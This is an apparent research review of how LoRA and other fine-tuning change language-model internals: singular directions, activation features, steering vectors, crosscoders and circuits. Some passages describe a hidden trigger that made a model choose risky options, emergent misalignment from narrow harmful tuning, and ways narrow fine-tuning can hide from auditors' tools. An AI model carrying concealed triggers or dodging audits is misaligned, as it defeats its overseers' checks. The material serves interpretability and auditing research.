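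They tested this by changing the strengths of the directions after training. Their method splits each update into its singular vectors and uses 128 examples to calculate how the loss responds to a change in each singular value. It then strengthens some directions and weakens others without changing the directions. They applied it only to the attention and MLP matrices that write to the residual stream, so they adjusted 1,024 singular values in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,152 in Qwen3-8B. They compared several rules for choosing the new strengths, including a random one.

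| Model and test | Original adapter | Random changes | Changes guided by signed gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, common-sense questions | 74.0% | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Llama, school mathematics | 65.7% | 66.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen, programming | 48.8% | 49.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen, following exact instructions | 59.0% | 59.7% | 17.3% |

The best of the four rules beat the original adapter in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but choosing the best rule after seeing the scores biases this comparison in the rules' favour. Some of the gains are also tiny. A gain of 0.6 points on the programming test is one problem out of 164. The clearest success is the 4.4-point gain on common-sense questions, which random changes did not reproduce. Strengths that lower the loss on the calibration examples can also badly damage a different ability, as the drop from 59.0% to 17.3% shows.

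This evidence does not directly establish that a few directions account for the adapter's gain on the task. If they did, randomly weakening some of them might hurt performance, but it never lowered performance by more than half a point, perhaps because the changes averaged out over many matrices. A more direct test would remove the singular directions one at a time and measure how much each removal reduces the adapter's gain.

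Hu and colleagues have more straightforward evidence, because they trained adapters with fewer directions from the start. When they adapted GPT-3's query and value matrices to translate questions into database queries, the model scored 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64, so one direction per matrix was enough for this task. However, the rank-1 adapter still had 192 pairs of directions in total, because it changed two matrices in each of 96 layers.

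Tian and colleagues studied a Qwen adapter for following instructions and found that updates in different layers wrote to similar subspaces of the residual stream. The attention and MLP updates within a layer also overlapped far more than random subspaces would. Many layers thus seem to push the activations in a small number of shared directions. But the study compared parts of the adapter with each other, so it doesn't show whether the base model already used those directions.

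### From singular vectors to mechanisms

An intruder can appear even when the adapter only amplifies a distinction that the base model already makes. Suppose the river and money senses of "bank" differ along a direction g in the output of one of the base model's weight matrices. Suppose also that g is an equal mixture of 100 of the matrix's singular vectors, so each has a cosine of only 0.1 with g. If the adapter adds a strong channel that separates the senses further along g, the tuned matrix will have a singular vector close to g. The test will count this vector as an intruder, although the adapter has only amplified an existing difference in the activations.

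Such cases may be common, because nothing makes the gradient line up with individual singular vectors. If a matrix can already write in every direction, an intruder is always a mixture of the old singular vectors. It is new in the sense that this mixture was not a separate, strong channel in the base matrix.

The intruder test also compares each matrix only with its own earlier version, so a direction that is new to one matrix may be one that another layer already wrote to. A researcher could check for this by comparing the intruders in each matrix that writes to the residual stream with the output directions of all the other such matrices.

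A model without intruder dimensions may still have new mechanisms. The many small changes that full fine-tuning makes could push later neurons past their activation thresholds, producing a new computation without any strong new singular vector.

Finally, the model's inputs activate some directions much more than others. An intruder whose input direction rarely occurs in the activations will have little effect on the output, however large its singular value, and a weak channel that most tokens activate may matter far more. The experiments that weakened intruders avoid this problem by measuring the model's behaviour, so they support a causal claim about forgetting. Finding out what an intruder does for the task would still require examining the activations.

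## Evidence from activation features

A sparse autoencoder lets researchers look for new directions in the activations without choosing the classes in advance. It approximates each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder gives every dictionary entry a score, and its decoder adds up the entries in proportion to their scores:

scores: z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

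approximation: ĥ = Dz + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and b is a constant vector, usually close to the average activation. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the scores, which keeps most scores at zero for any one token. Researchers call the dictionary's entries features and label each one by reading the passages where it scores highest. Because only a few features are active at once, the dictionary can hold many more features than the activations have dimensions.

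### Autoencoders trained on the difference

In a preprint, Prasanth K trained autoencoders on the difference between the tuned and base models' activations to isolate what an adapter adds. The adapters had ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32 and modified the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B. They were trained on 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. Prasanth K recorded the difference in the residual stream after six of the 42 layers and trained one autoencoder for each rank and layer, 24 in all. Each had 16,384 features in 3,584 dimensions. For comparison, Prasanth K used Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for the base model.

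Gemma Scope's reconstruction error was 1.13 to 2.46 times the length of the difference, which is worse than the error of 1 that an output of zero would give. The new autoencoders had errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on new text. Their features also differed from Gemma Scope's, with an average best cosine of 0.071 and an average principal angle of 73.7 degrees between the strongest 256 directions of each dictionary. Prasanth K concludes that adapters work in a subspace separate from the base model's features, so auditors who rely on base-model tools may not see what an adapter contributes.

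The geometry supports this much less than it seems to, because random directions would give nearly the same numbers:

| Measure | Reported | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Average best cosine | 0.071 | about 0.067 |
| Median best cosine | 0.066 to 0.067 | about 0.066 |
| Average principal angle | 73.7° | about 77° |
| Principal angles above 70° | 66% | about 75% |
| Principal angles below 20° | 0% | 0% |

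The typical new feature is as similar to its closest Gemma Scope feature as a random vector would be, and the subspaces are slightly closer than random ones. The clearest departure from chance also suggests sharing, because between 0.2% and 0.6% of the new features (roughly 40 to 100) have a cosine similarity above 0.3 with a Gemma Scope feature. Random vectors would almost never reach 0.3 in this many dimensions.

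A chance-level match could mean that the adapter writes in directions unrelated to the base features, or that the new dictionary is poorly learned. Autoencoders typically start from random directions, and a feature that never activates barely moves from its starting point. These autoencoders trained on only about a million tokens, and Prasanth K doesn't report how many features stayed inactive. If most were inactive, their cosines would be at chance regardless of what the adapter did.

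The preprint also lacks a comparison between two autoencoders trained on the base model. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) cites an estimate by Paulo and Belrose that large autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds share about 30% of their features, counting a cosine similarity above 0.7 as a match. In Prasanth K's comparison, at most 0.02% of the features exceeded that threshold. Different random seeds alone probably can't explain so few matches, but differences in the input and the amount of training might.

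### What the difference contains

The reconstruction errors are weak evidence of new directions too, because Gemma Scope was trained to reconstruct whole activations, not the differences between two models' activations. Suppose activations average 100 in one dimension, so b is 100, and one feature measures how far an activation rises above that. On one token, the base model's value is 103 and the tuned model's is 106, so the adapter has doubled the feature from 3 to 6. The autoencoder could reconstruct either value perfectly. But if it receives the difference, 3, it subtracts 100, replaces the negative result with zero and adds 100 back. The output is 100, an error of 97 on an input of 3, even though the adapter only amplified an existing feature.

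The same problem undermines another result in the preprint. At every layer and rank that Prasanth K lists, more than 93% of the Gemma Scope features that responded to the difference were inactive on the base activation. In the example, the encoder can't detect its own feature in the difference, so the features that do respond are weak evidence of what the adapter changed.

Prasanth K also treats the difference as BAx, the output of a single update. This is correct for one matrix that receives the same input in both models, but by layer 38 the difference combines updates from dozens of layers with the frozen layers' responses to them. Its average length grew about 18-fold between layers 5 and 38. A rank-4 update can change a matrix's output in only four directions, yet the difference varied in all 3,584 dimensions. Much of what the autoencoders learned may therefore be the base model's response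 to a small change.

Finally, the tuned models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, so the features had no change in behaviour to explain. Prasanth K calls this the study's main limitation, because it ruled out a causal test. The study shows that an autoencoder trained on activation differences reconstructs them better than one trained on whole activations, but not that the adapter created new features.

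### Adapters that act like a steering vector

Some adapters are so simple that one direction describes most of what they do. A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding it is equivalent to changing a layer's bias, b:

steering: Wh + b + mv

LoRA: Wh + b + sBAh

Here v is the steering vector and m is its strength. If Ah hardly varies between tokens, BAh is nearly constant, so the two formulas give nearly the same result.

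*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* found adapters close to this and tested whether the vector alone could cause the behaviour. In out-of-context reasoning, a model has to work out something that no training example states. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on distances between "City 12345" and other cities, then asked it which city "City 12345" was. They trained other models to choose risky options, then asked them to describe their own attitude to risk, or to predict the outputs of an unnamed function, then asked them to describe the function.

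The researchers used rank-64 adapters on the MLP matrices. An adapter in the single best layer did at least as well as adapters in all layers. They then averaged the adapter's outputs, removed the adapter and added the average as a fixed steering vector. On the function task, this vector matched LoRA in some early layers, but its results varied more and it generalised less well. Steering vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as LoRA on all three tasks.

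They suggest that the base model already represents the relevant concept and that the vector pushes activations towards it. This fits some of their evidence, such as the model trained to be safe, where the tokens most aligned with the adapter's vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. But the vector for Tokyo had no recognisable meaning, and five training runs on the same function produced vectors with low cosine similarity to each other. If the base model had a single direction for the concept, training should have found it repeatedly. The vectors from these runs might still share a small component that later layers use, while most of each vector has no effect. The adapters may be reusing a response in the later layers that many different vectors might produce.

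A constant vector can even produce conditional behaviour. The researchers trained a model to choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A fixed vector at the last token achieved close to 100% accuracy on new examples. It apparently changed the last token's query so that the frozen attention heads attended to the trigger when it was present. When the researchers restored the base model's query vectors in all layers, the trigger stopped working. This looks like reconnecting existing mechanisms, although neither the vector nor LoRA enabled the model to report that it had a trigger.

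### Constant shifts after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic often shifts a model's activations by a roughly constant amount. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) compared 33 narrowly tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with their originals. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in activations across 10,000 unrelated texts. For a model tuned on risky financial advice, the average difference decoded into words such as "stocks" and "investments". An AI agent that saw these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models, even with ten times as many questions.

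To test whether the shift mattered, they replaced the tuned activation along that one direction with the base model's value. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested. In a Qwen and a Llama model, it also lowered the loss on general text, so the shift had helped with the narrow topic but hurt performance on general text. In the Gemma model, the loss on general text rose slightly, by about as much as in control experiments with other directions. They interpret the shift as overfitting to what all the training examples had in common. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the shift considerably, and models tuned for general chat showed little or no trace of it.

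These experiments concern narrow fine-tuning in general, but LoRA can spread a narrow change in a similar way. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to tune 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or risky financial advice. Such models often give harmful answers to unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The adapters shifted the activations for training prompts and for unrelated test prompts in similar directions. At the last token of the prompt, the shifts were more alike when the two kinds of prompt overlapped more in the original model.

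This suggests that the adapters respond to similarities the model had already learned. In a separate analysis, activations from before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful the tuned model's answers were. These results are correlational, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the original model used the shifted directions.

### A reasoning adapter with one direction per matrix

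Rank-1 adapters offer a cleaner view, because each one reads a single number from the activations. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained such adapters on all seven attention and MLP matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The data were 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The 448 adapters had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, but closed most of the gap to full fine-tuning:

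| Test | Original | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% |

For each token, the adapters therefore produce 448 numbers. One of these is consistently active on the word "Wait", with which reasoning models often begin to reconsider an answer. An AI judge rated 22% of the adapters as having one clear meaning, about the same share as for ordinary MLP neurons. Ward, Riechers and Shai then trained an autoencoder on the 448 numbers, and the judge rated 62% of its features as clear. Unlike Prasanth K's autoencoders, this one takes as input only what the adapters read, so later effects in the frozen layers don't obscure it.

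Removing all the attention adapters lowered performance but left the model better than the original. Removing all the MLP adapters damaged performance severely, making the model worse than the original on one of the three tests. Steering the model with individual adapter directions gave inconclusive results, and noticeable effects required more than 50 times the normal strength. The adapters as a whole clearly cause the improvement, but the role of any single direction remains uncertain.

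The experiment doesn't show whether the input directions were meaningful before training. A researcher could check by running the original model on the same text and measuring its activations along those directions. If the activation along an adapter's direction still rose at "Wait", the adapter would be responding to something the original model already represented. If it didn't, the signal would depend on changes in earlier layers.

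### Old directions with new effects

Reasoning models provide the clearest example of fine-tuning that puts a direction already in the base model to a new use. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version tuned to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning. They did not use LoRA, but their causal test would work equally well on an adapter.

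They ran both models on the same reasoning texts and recorded layer 10 activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking. In each model, they subtracted the overall average activation from the average at those tokens. The resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which is far above chance, although using the same texts can inflate this number, as explained earlier.

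Adding the base model's vector to the tuned model's activations made the tuned model backtrack much more often, about as effectively as adding its own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The tuned model had therefore learned to respond differently to a direction that both models contain, which counts as reconnecting under this report's definitions.

The vector does more than raise the probability of the word "Wait". It outperformed several controls, including random noise and vectors for other kinds of reasoning step, though noise also had some effect. But the direction is active throughout the text, often where no backtracking follows, and backtracking also occurs without it, so it is at most one part of the mechanism. The researchers tested only one tuned model.

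Venhoff and colleagues tried to rebuild tuned reasoning models from their base models. They used a small autoencoder to sort the tuned model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they trained a vector that made the base model more likely to produce the tuned model's next token. The base model then wrote the solution. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the researchers steered the base model with the vector for the kind of step that the tuned model's activations indicated.

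The success of this method depended on how the developers had trained the reasoning model. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 for three models built on Qwen2.5-32B:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Rewards for its own solutions | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill | Imitation of a teacher | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
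| QwQ | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics tests, steering closed an average of 76% of the gap for the four reward-trained models and about 8% for the four trained to imitate a teacher. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for the imitation-trained models, which matches their table if QwQ is included. They conclude that reward training mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while imitation adds new ones.

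The controls support the first half of that conclusion. In the two reward-trained models tested, steering with the right vectors closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing the kind of step at random closed 20% to 28%, and using random vectors widened the gap. However, the tuned model still determined when steering was applied. The vectors were also found through training, so they might work through directions that are normally dormant in the base model.

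The second half is less certain. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that steering may fail because their search missed the right vectors. They tested the same pair of models as Ward, Lin and colleagues, and steering closed none of the gap on average. This fits the backtracking result, because the base model contains a relevant direction but that direction doesn't make it backtrack. Imitation could add a new response to an existing direction, even if the behaviour itself is new.

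The rank-1 adapters also learned by imitating a teacher, yet they closed 73% to 90% of the gap to full fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the starting model and tests differ, but it suggests that 448 small updates can do things that a few steering vectors in one layer can't, and that even a very small adapter can be complex.

### Features that appear only in the tuned model

A crosscoder is a single autoencoder trained on the activations of both models. Each feature has one score per token but two directions, one for reconstructing the base model's activation and one for the tuned model's. If the base direction shrinks to zero length, the feature appears to be new.

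Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that the standard training method produces many false examples. It penalises the length of each direction, so it can erase weak ones. Suppose a feature with a score of 1 has a true length of 10 in the tuned model and 0.5 in the base model. For the base direction, training picks the length b that minimises

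(0.5 − b)² + λb

With λ = 1, the best b is 0, while the tuned direction shrinks only from 10 to 9.5. The feature then looks entirely new, although fine-tuning amplified an existing feature 20-fold. A feature can also look new if the crosscoder describes the same concept with a different combination of features in the base model.

The test was run on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. With the standard crosscoder, 3,176 features appeared to exist only in the chat model, but most failed the test because they still helped to explain the base model's activations. Training with BatchTopK, which keeps only the highest scores and doesn't penalise vector length, yielded fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed. These included features for false statements by the user and for several kinds of harmful request.

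To test causality, they added sets of features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions differed from the chat model's own. Adding all the features reduced this difference by 59% over whole answers and by 78% over the first nine tokens they measured. For those early tokens, adding the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK features reduced it by 50%, while adding the less specific half reduced it by only 6%.

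The features that looked newest therefore mattered most at the start of an answer. But Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates on different text. About 40% of the chat-only features responded mainly to the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The test also used the chat model for the remaining layers, so it can't show whether the base model could have used the features.

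In *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, Blackwell applied crosscoders to Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned with rank-16 LoRA adapters. At 70 billion parameters, the Alpaca adapter changed the model's features least but its outputs most, while an adapter for advertising copy did the reverse. When Blackwell moved the features that the crosscoder had identified in the Alpaca model towards their base values, the outputs moved partway back too, but changing random features did not have this effect.

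Blackwell infers that the Alpaca adapter mostly reweights existing circuits, which is nearly the opposite of Prasanth K's conclusion about adapters trained on the same dataset. The models and the amount of training differ, so both could be right, but neither result is strong. Blackwell's post summarises a forthcoming paper, and its main correlation, −0.80 between internal change and output change, comes from only four datasets. If the four datasets were ranked at random on both measures, a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would occur a third of the time.

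### Inspecting a tuned model with base-model tools

An auditor who has only a base-model autoencoder should apply it to the tuned model's whole activations, not to the difference between the two models' activations. But if the adapter's contribution makes up 5% of the squared length of the activations, the autoencoder could miss all of it and still reconstruct 95%. The auditor should therefore reconstruct both models' activations and check how much of the difference the reconstructions preserve.

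Reused features can also mislead an auditor. A monitor for the backtracking direction would detect it in both Llama models, but the direction causes backtracking only in the tuned one. A feature that had no harmful effect in the base model could trigger a new behaviour after fine-tuning, with no change in its direction or activity. Labels from the base model describe when a feature is active, so the auditor has to repeat the steering and removal experiments in the tuned model to learn what the feature now does.

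If the base weights are available, a first check for narrow fine-tuning that takes little compute is to average the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations on unrelated text. Finding no trace is only weak evidence that the model wasn't narrowly fine-tuned, because mixing ordinary text into the training data weakens the trace. When the data contained equal amounts of ordinary text and fine-tuning examples, none of the AI agents in the narrow fine-tuning experiments could reliably identify the fine-tuning topic.

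If the developer has kept the LoRA adapter separate from the base weights, the auditor can also record the r numbers that A produces at each token and see which text activates them. She can then switch off one layer's adapter at a time and measure how the outputs change. Neither step depends on the base model's dictionary, so both would work whether the adapter's directions are old or new.

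## Evidence from circuits

A new direction matters for a task only if other parts of the model use it. Circuit analysis tests this by tracing which components produce an answer and how information passes between them. The conclusions of the two circuit studies introduced earlier seem to conflict. Prakash and colleagues describe an existing mechanism that improved, while Wang and colleagues, studying arithmetic, describe a new circuit.

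### How researchers find and score a circuit

*Path patching* changes a component's output for only one later component, so it tests a single connection, whereas ordinary activation patching changes the output for every later component. Prakash and colleagues used path patching on prompts like "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q. Box F contains the", which a model should complete with "apple". They paired each prompt with a corrupted one that had different objects and labels.

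Suppose the model gives "apple" a probability of 0.6. The researcher picks one attention head and lets the output layer receive that head's output from the corrupted prompt, while everything else stays the same. If the probability falls to 0.45, the head's score is

(0.45 − 0.6) / 0.6 = −0.25

The heads with the most negative scores form the last stage of the circuit. The next step is to look for earlier heads that affect this stage, working backwards through the model.

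Testing every connection this way takes one run of the model per connection. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of edges in GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, at around 10,000. *Edge attribution patching* replaces the separate runs with an estimate. It uses the value each edge carries on the clean and corrupted prompts, together with the gradient of the loss, which a computer can calculate for all edges at once:

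edge score ≈ (corrupted value − clean value) × gradient

This approximation works badly when the loss doesn't change linearly with an edge's value. Suppose the loss stays at 0 until the value reaches 1, then rises by 1 for each further unit. Changing the value from 0 to 4 raises the loss by 3, but the edge gets a score of 0 because the gradient at 0 is 0. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two values. With five steps, at 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4, the average gradient is 0.8. Multiplying that by the change of 4 gives a score of 3.2, which is close to the true effect of 3.

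Both methods rank heads or edges, and the researcher has to decide how many to keep. She can check her choice by measuring *faithfulness*. She replaces the output of each component outside the circuit with its average value and calculates what share of the full model's performance remains. If the model answers 80% of questions correctly and the circuit alone answers 72%, the faithfulness is 0.9. Because faithfulness is measured relative to the full model's performance, a circuit can be perfectly faithful to a model that is usually wrong.

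### The box task before and after fine-tuning

The box study is the founding result for reuse in circuits. The 72 heads that Prakash and colleagues found in LLaMA-7B form four groups:

1. Five *structure readers* appear to gather information at the earlier mention of the box's label.
2. Twenty *position detectors*, at the label in the question, pick up where in the list the right object stands.
3. Seven *position transmitters* carry that position to the last token.
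4. Forty *value fetchers* use the position to attend to the object and copy it to the output.

The model therefore finds "apple" mainly by its place in the list. Prakash and colleagues confirmed this by patching between prompts. If one prompt asks about the first box and another asks about the third, copying the position from the second run into the first should make the model name the first prompt's third object. They found that the same groups performed the same functions in the tuned models.

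One of these models was Goat-7B, the LoRA-tuned arithmetic model mentioned earlier. The table shows both models' accuracy with different sets of heads left active.

| Heads left active | LLaMA-7B | Goat-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 82% |
| LLaMA's circuit (72 heads) | 66% | 73% |
| Goat's circuit (175 heads) | 77% | 81% |
| Random heads, as many as in LLaMA's circuit | 0% | 1% |

Prakash and colleagues identified the circuit LLaMA uses to track which object is in which box, then tested the same circuit in Goat, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, without adjusting it. In Goat, the circuit alone has an accuracy of 0.73, compared with 0.82 for the full model, which gives a faithfulness of 0.89 (0.73/0.82). Chance accuracy is 14%, because there are seven boxes.

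"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms" introduced cross-model activation patching to find the source of the improvement, copying the outputs of Goat's attention heads into LLaMA one group at a time. Copying the outputs of the value fetchers alone raised LLaMA's accuracy to Goat's, and copying those of the position transmitters also raised it substantially. LLaMA's frozen layers could therefore use the outputs of Goat's heads, which would have been unlikely if fine-tuning had moved the information to unrelated directions.

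The patch shows which heads carry the improvement, but not which weights produced it. The value fetchers come last and their output contains the answer, so it includes the benefit of every earlier change. The patched heads also came from Goat's larger circuit, and some are not in LLaMA's.

### The hundred extra heads

That larger circuit is the study's evidence for extension, and it deserves as much weight as the faithfulness score. Prakash and colleagues concluded from its size that fine-tuning had added components. A model fully fine-tuned on the same arithmetic also had a circuit of 175 heads, so the growth isn't specific to LoRA.

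"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms" describes Goat's circuit as approximately a superset of LLaMA's, but only 54 of LLaMA's 72 heads appear in the same group in Goat. Another five heads are grouped with the value fetchers in LLaMA but with the position transmitters in Goat. They may have changed roles, or the two groups may be hard to tell apart, since both work at the last token.

The difference in circuit size is also partly a result of the method. Path patching provides no natural cut-off, so Prakash and colleagues started with 90 heads for LLaMA and 200 for Goat, then removed those that contributed less than 1%. This eliminated 18 heads from LLaMA's set and 25 from Goat's, leaving 72 and 175. The gap was therefore present before pruning.

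Many of the extra heads were probably useful before fine-tuning. With only Goat's 175 heads active, the untuned LLaMA scored 77%, 11 points more than with either its own 72 heads or all its heads. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the heads outside the circuit push the model away from the right answer. If so, Goat's gain could come partly from suppressing their effect.

A completeness test also supports this reading. With the position transmitters removed, the full LLaMA model still answered 23% of the questions correctly, while its 72-head circuit answered only 2%. LLaMA must therefore have heads outside the circuit that can do some of the same work. An extra head in Goat's circuit may be one that LLaMA already used weakly or as a backup, rather than a new component for the task.

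Two other early studies favoured reuse. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) concluded that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. They argued that it usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, which can make an ability seem to have changed or disappeared. Their experiments included small transformers built with Tracr, a tool that turns a program into weights, so they knew the original mechanism exactly. Prakash and colleagues thought their experiments on established language models were closer to real use.

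*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2024) studies the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Wang and colleagues group it with the box study as evidence that fine-tuning only adds some components to circuits. But GPT-2 already completes about 98% of such sentences correctly, which leaves little for fine-tuning to add.

### Arithmetic that the base model gets wrong

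Wang and colleagues chose tasks with much more room for improvement. They used LoRA to tune Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on five kinds of problem: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. In the main comparison, the base model solved 16% to 40% of the problems; after tuning with rank-32 LoRA, it solved 80% to 99%.

They saved checkpoints of the model during training and used EAP-IG to find the circuit in each one, keeping the 5% of edges with the highest scores. The circuits were more than 70% faithful throughout. They then counted the nodes and edges that entered or left the circuit between checkpoints, divided by the size of the initial circuit, and averaged the results. The twofold to threefold difference between edges and nodes comes from the three tasks they highlight.

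For addition and subtraction, most of the changed edges were in the middle layers, where the word-sense study also found its new directions. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The circuits for the other kinds of problem relied more on later layers.

The ratio of two to three is hard to interpret because even random changes would affect edges much more than nodes. A node stays in a circuit as long as any of its edges does. If each edge independently had a 10% chance of dropping out between checkpoints, a node with three edges would have only a one in a thousand chance of dropping out.

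The cut-off can also make the circuit appear to change more than it does. Suppose the cut-off is a score of 1, and two edges score 1.01 and 0.99. If these scores swap at the next checkpoint, the method records one edge removed and one added, although the computation has barely changed. If they swap back, it records two more changes, although the final circuit is the same as the first. Adding up the changes between checkpoints can therefore exaggerate how much the circuit has changed overall. Comparing the first and last circuits directly would avoid this, but edges near the cut-off would still cause some noise.

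Wang and colleagues tested how stable the circuits were by altering 10% to 90% of the problems, for example changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15, and searching for the circuit again. The edges of the original and new circuits overlapped much more in the base and tuned models than in a model with random weights, so the circuits reflect real structure in the trained models. The same test could provide a baseline for measuring the effect of fine-tuning. If altering the problems changes a tenth of the edges in a single model, only changes beyond a tenth between the base and tuned models need to be attributed to fine-tuning.

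The appendices show that the pattern doesn't depend on LoRA, since edges also changed more than nodes with full fine-tuning, with two other parameter-efficient methods, and in two larger models. One of those methods, IA3, only multiplies some of the model's activations by learned factors. It changed the circuits less than LoRA did, but Wang and colleagues still describe the result as a new circuit. Rescaling existing signals alone can therefore change which edges rank in the top 5%, so a "new circuit" in this sense doesn't require new directions.

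A faithful circuit for addition mostly reproduces wrong answers before fine-tuning and mostly right ones afterwards. The fine-tuned model therefore computes its answers differently, as expected from its gain in accuracy, but this comparison doesn't show whether the base model already had the parts of a correct method and failed to combine them.

### Using the changed edges to choose ranks

Wang and colleagues also used their findings to improve LoRA. Their method, CircuitLoRA, compares the circuits before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run and selects the five layers whose edges changed most. It then trains a new adapter with rank 32 in those layers and rank 8 in the others. As a control, they gave the higher rank to five random layers. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs.

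| Task | Base model | LoRA, rank 16 | Random layers | CircuitLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 78.4% | 77.5% | 82.7% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Sequences | 15.7% | 83.4% | 81.7% | 92.2% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.2% | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| Linear functions | 32.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% | 99.4% |

The abstract's average improvement of 2.46% over standard LoRA matches the average gain over rank 16, in percentage points, across these five tasks and four other ranges of addition and subtraction. CircuitLoRA also trained about a fifth fewer parameters. Its average advantage over random layers was larger, 4.0 points, which suggests that the circuits are a useful guide to where to add capacity.

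However, the learning rate may explain part of the gain. For sequences, which contributed by far the largest improvement, the selected layers used a learning rate of 0.0006, twice that of ordinary LoRA. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the random layers also used the higher rate. A second configuration supposedly uses rank 64 in the selected layers and rank 32 elsewhere, but its listed parameter count is lower than that for rank 32 everywhere. The count would fit rank 16 in the other layers.

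The method also takes a lot of computation, because the engineer has to fine-tune the model once to choose the ranks and then again using those ranks. *IFCLoRA* (2026) proposes assigning the ranks before any fine-tuning, partly to avoid the heavy computation of extracting a full circuit.

### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and colleagues object that earlier studies used easy tasks, which could explain the disagreement, since LLaMA solved 66% of the box problems and Pythia solved far fewer of the arithmetic ones. But the training data also differed. Goat improved at tracking boxes after training on arithmetic, so it had no examples from which to build a circuit specifically for boxes, while Pythia trained on the same kind of problem it was tested on. A study of a difficult task with unrelated training data, or of an easy task with training on that task, could separate the two explanations.

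The addition problems can also be used to test whether mastery explains the difference. Pythia's accuracy before training is 47% for numbers up to 100 and 10% for numbers up to 500. If mastery is the explanation, the same training should change the circuit more for the larger numbers.

The studies also compared different units. Prakash and colleagues compared attention heads and left every MLP active, so their comparison could not detect a new computation inside an MLP. Wang and colleagues included MLPs and compared individual edges. Researchers are likely to find less reuse when they compare finer units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how much of the circuit for a single input also belongs to the shared circuit for the task. Within the same model and task, the median was 88.6% for whole components and 3.9% for neurons. According to the paper, high reuse also doesn't prove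 that the task needs the shared components.

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) addressed this disagreement in *Rewired or Gated?* by measuring heads and edges in the same models. They compared three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions, so the result concerns fine-tuning in general and not LoRA. Each prompt stated something false, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and then asked for the fact. The base models followed the false statement 65% to 87% of the time, compared with 22% to 37% for the tuned models.

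The important heads were largely the same before and after tuning. Their overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was 0.60 to 0.82. For the top 50 edges it was 0.39 to 0.61, so 28 to 38 of the 50 were the same. The ranking of all edges also stayed similar, with correlations of about 0.7. Pandere and colleagues infer that tuning mainly changed which mid-ranked edges made the top 50, as one would expect near a cut-off.

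Interventions on the heads supported this. Suppressing five heads that carry information from the prompt reduced the rate at which the base models followed the false statement by 31 to 83 percentage points. The rate also fell in the tuned models, but by less, since they rarely followed the statement to begin with. Suppressing random heads in the later layers made almost no difference.

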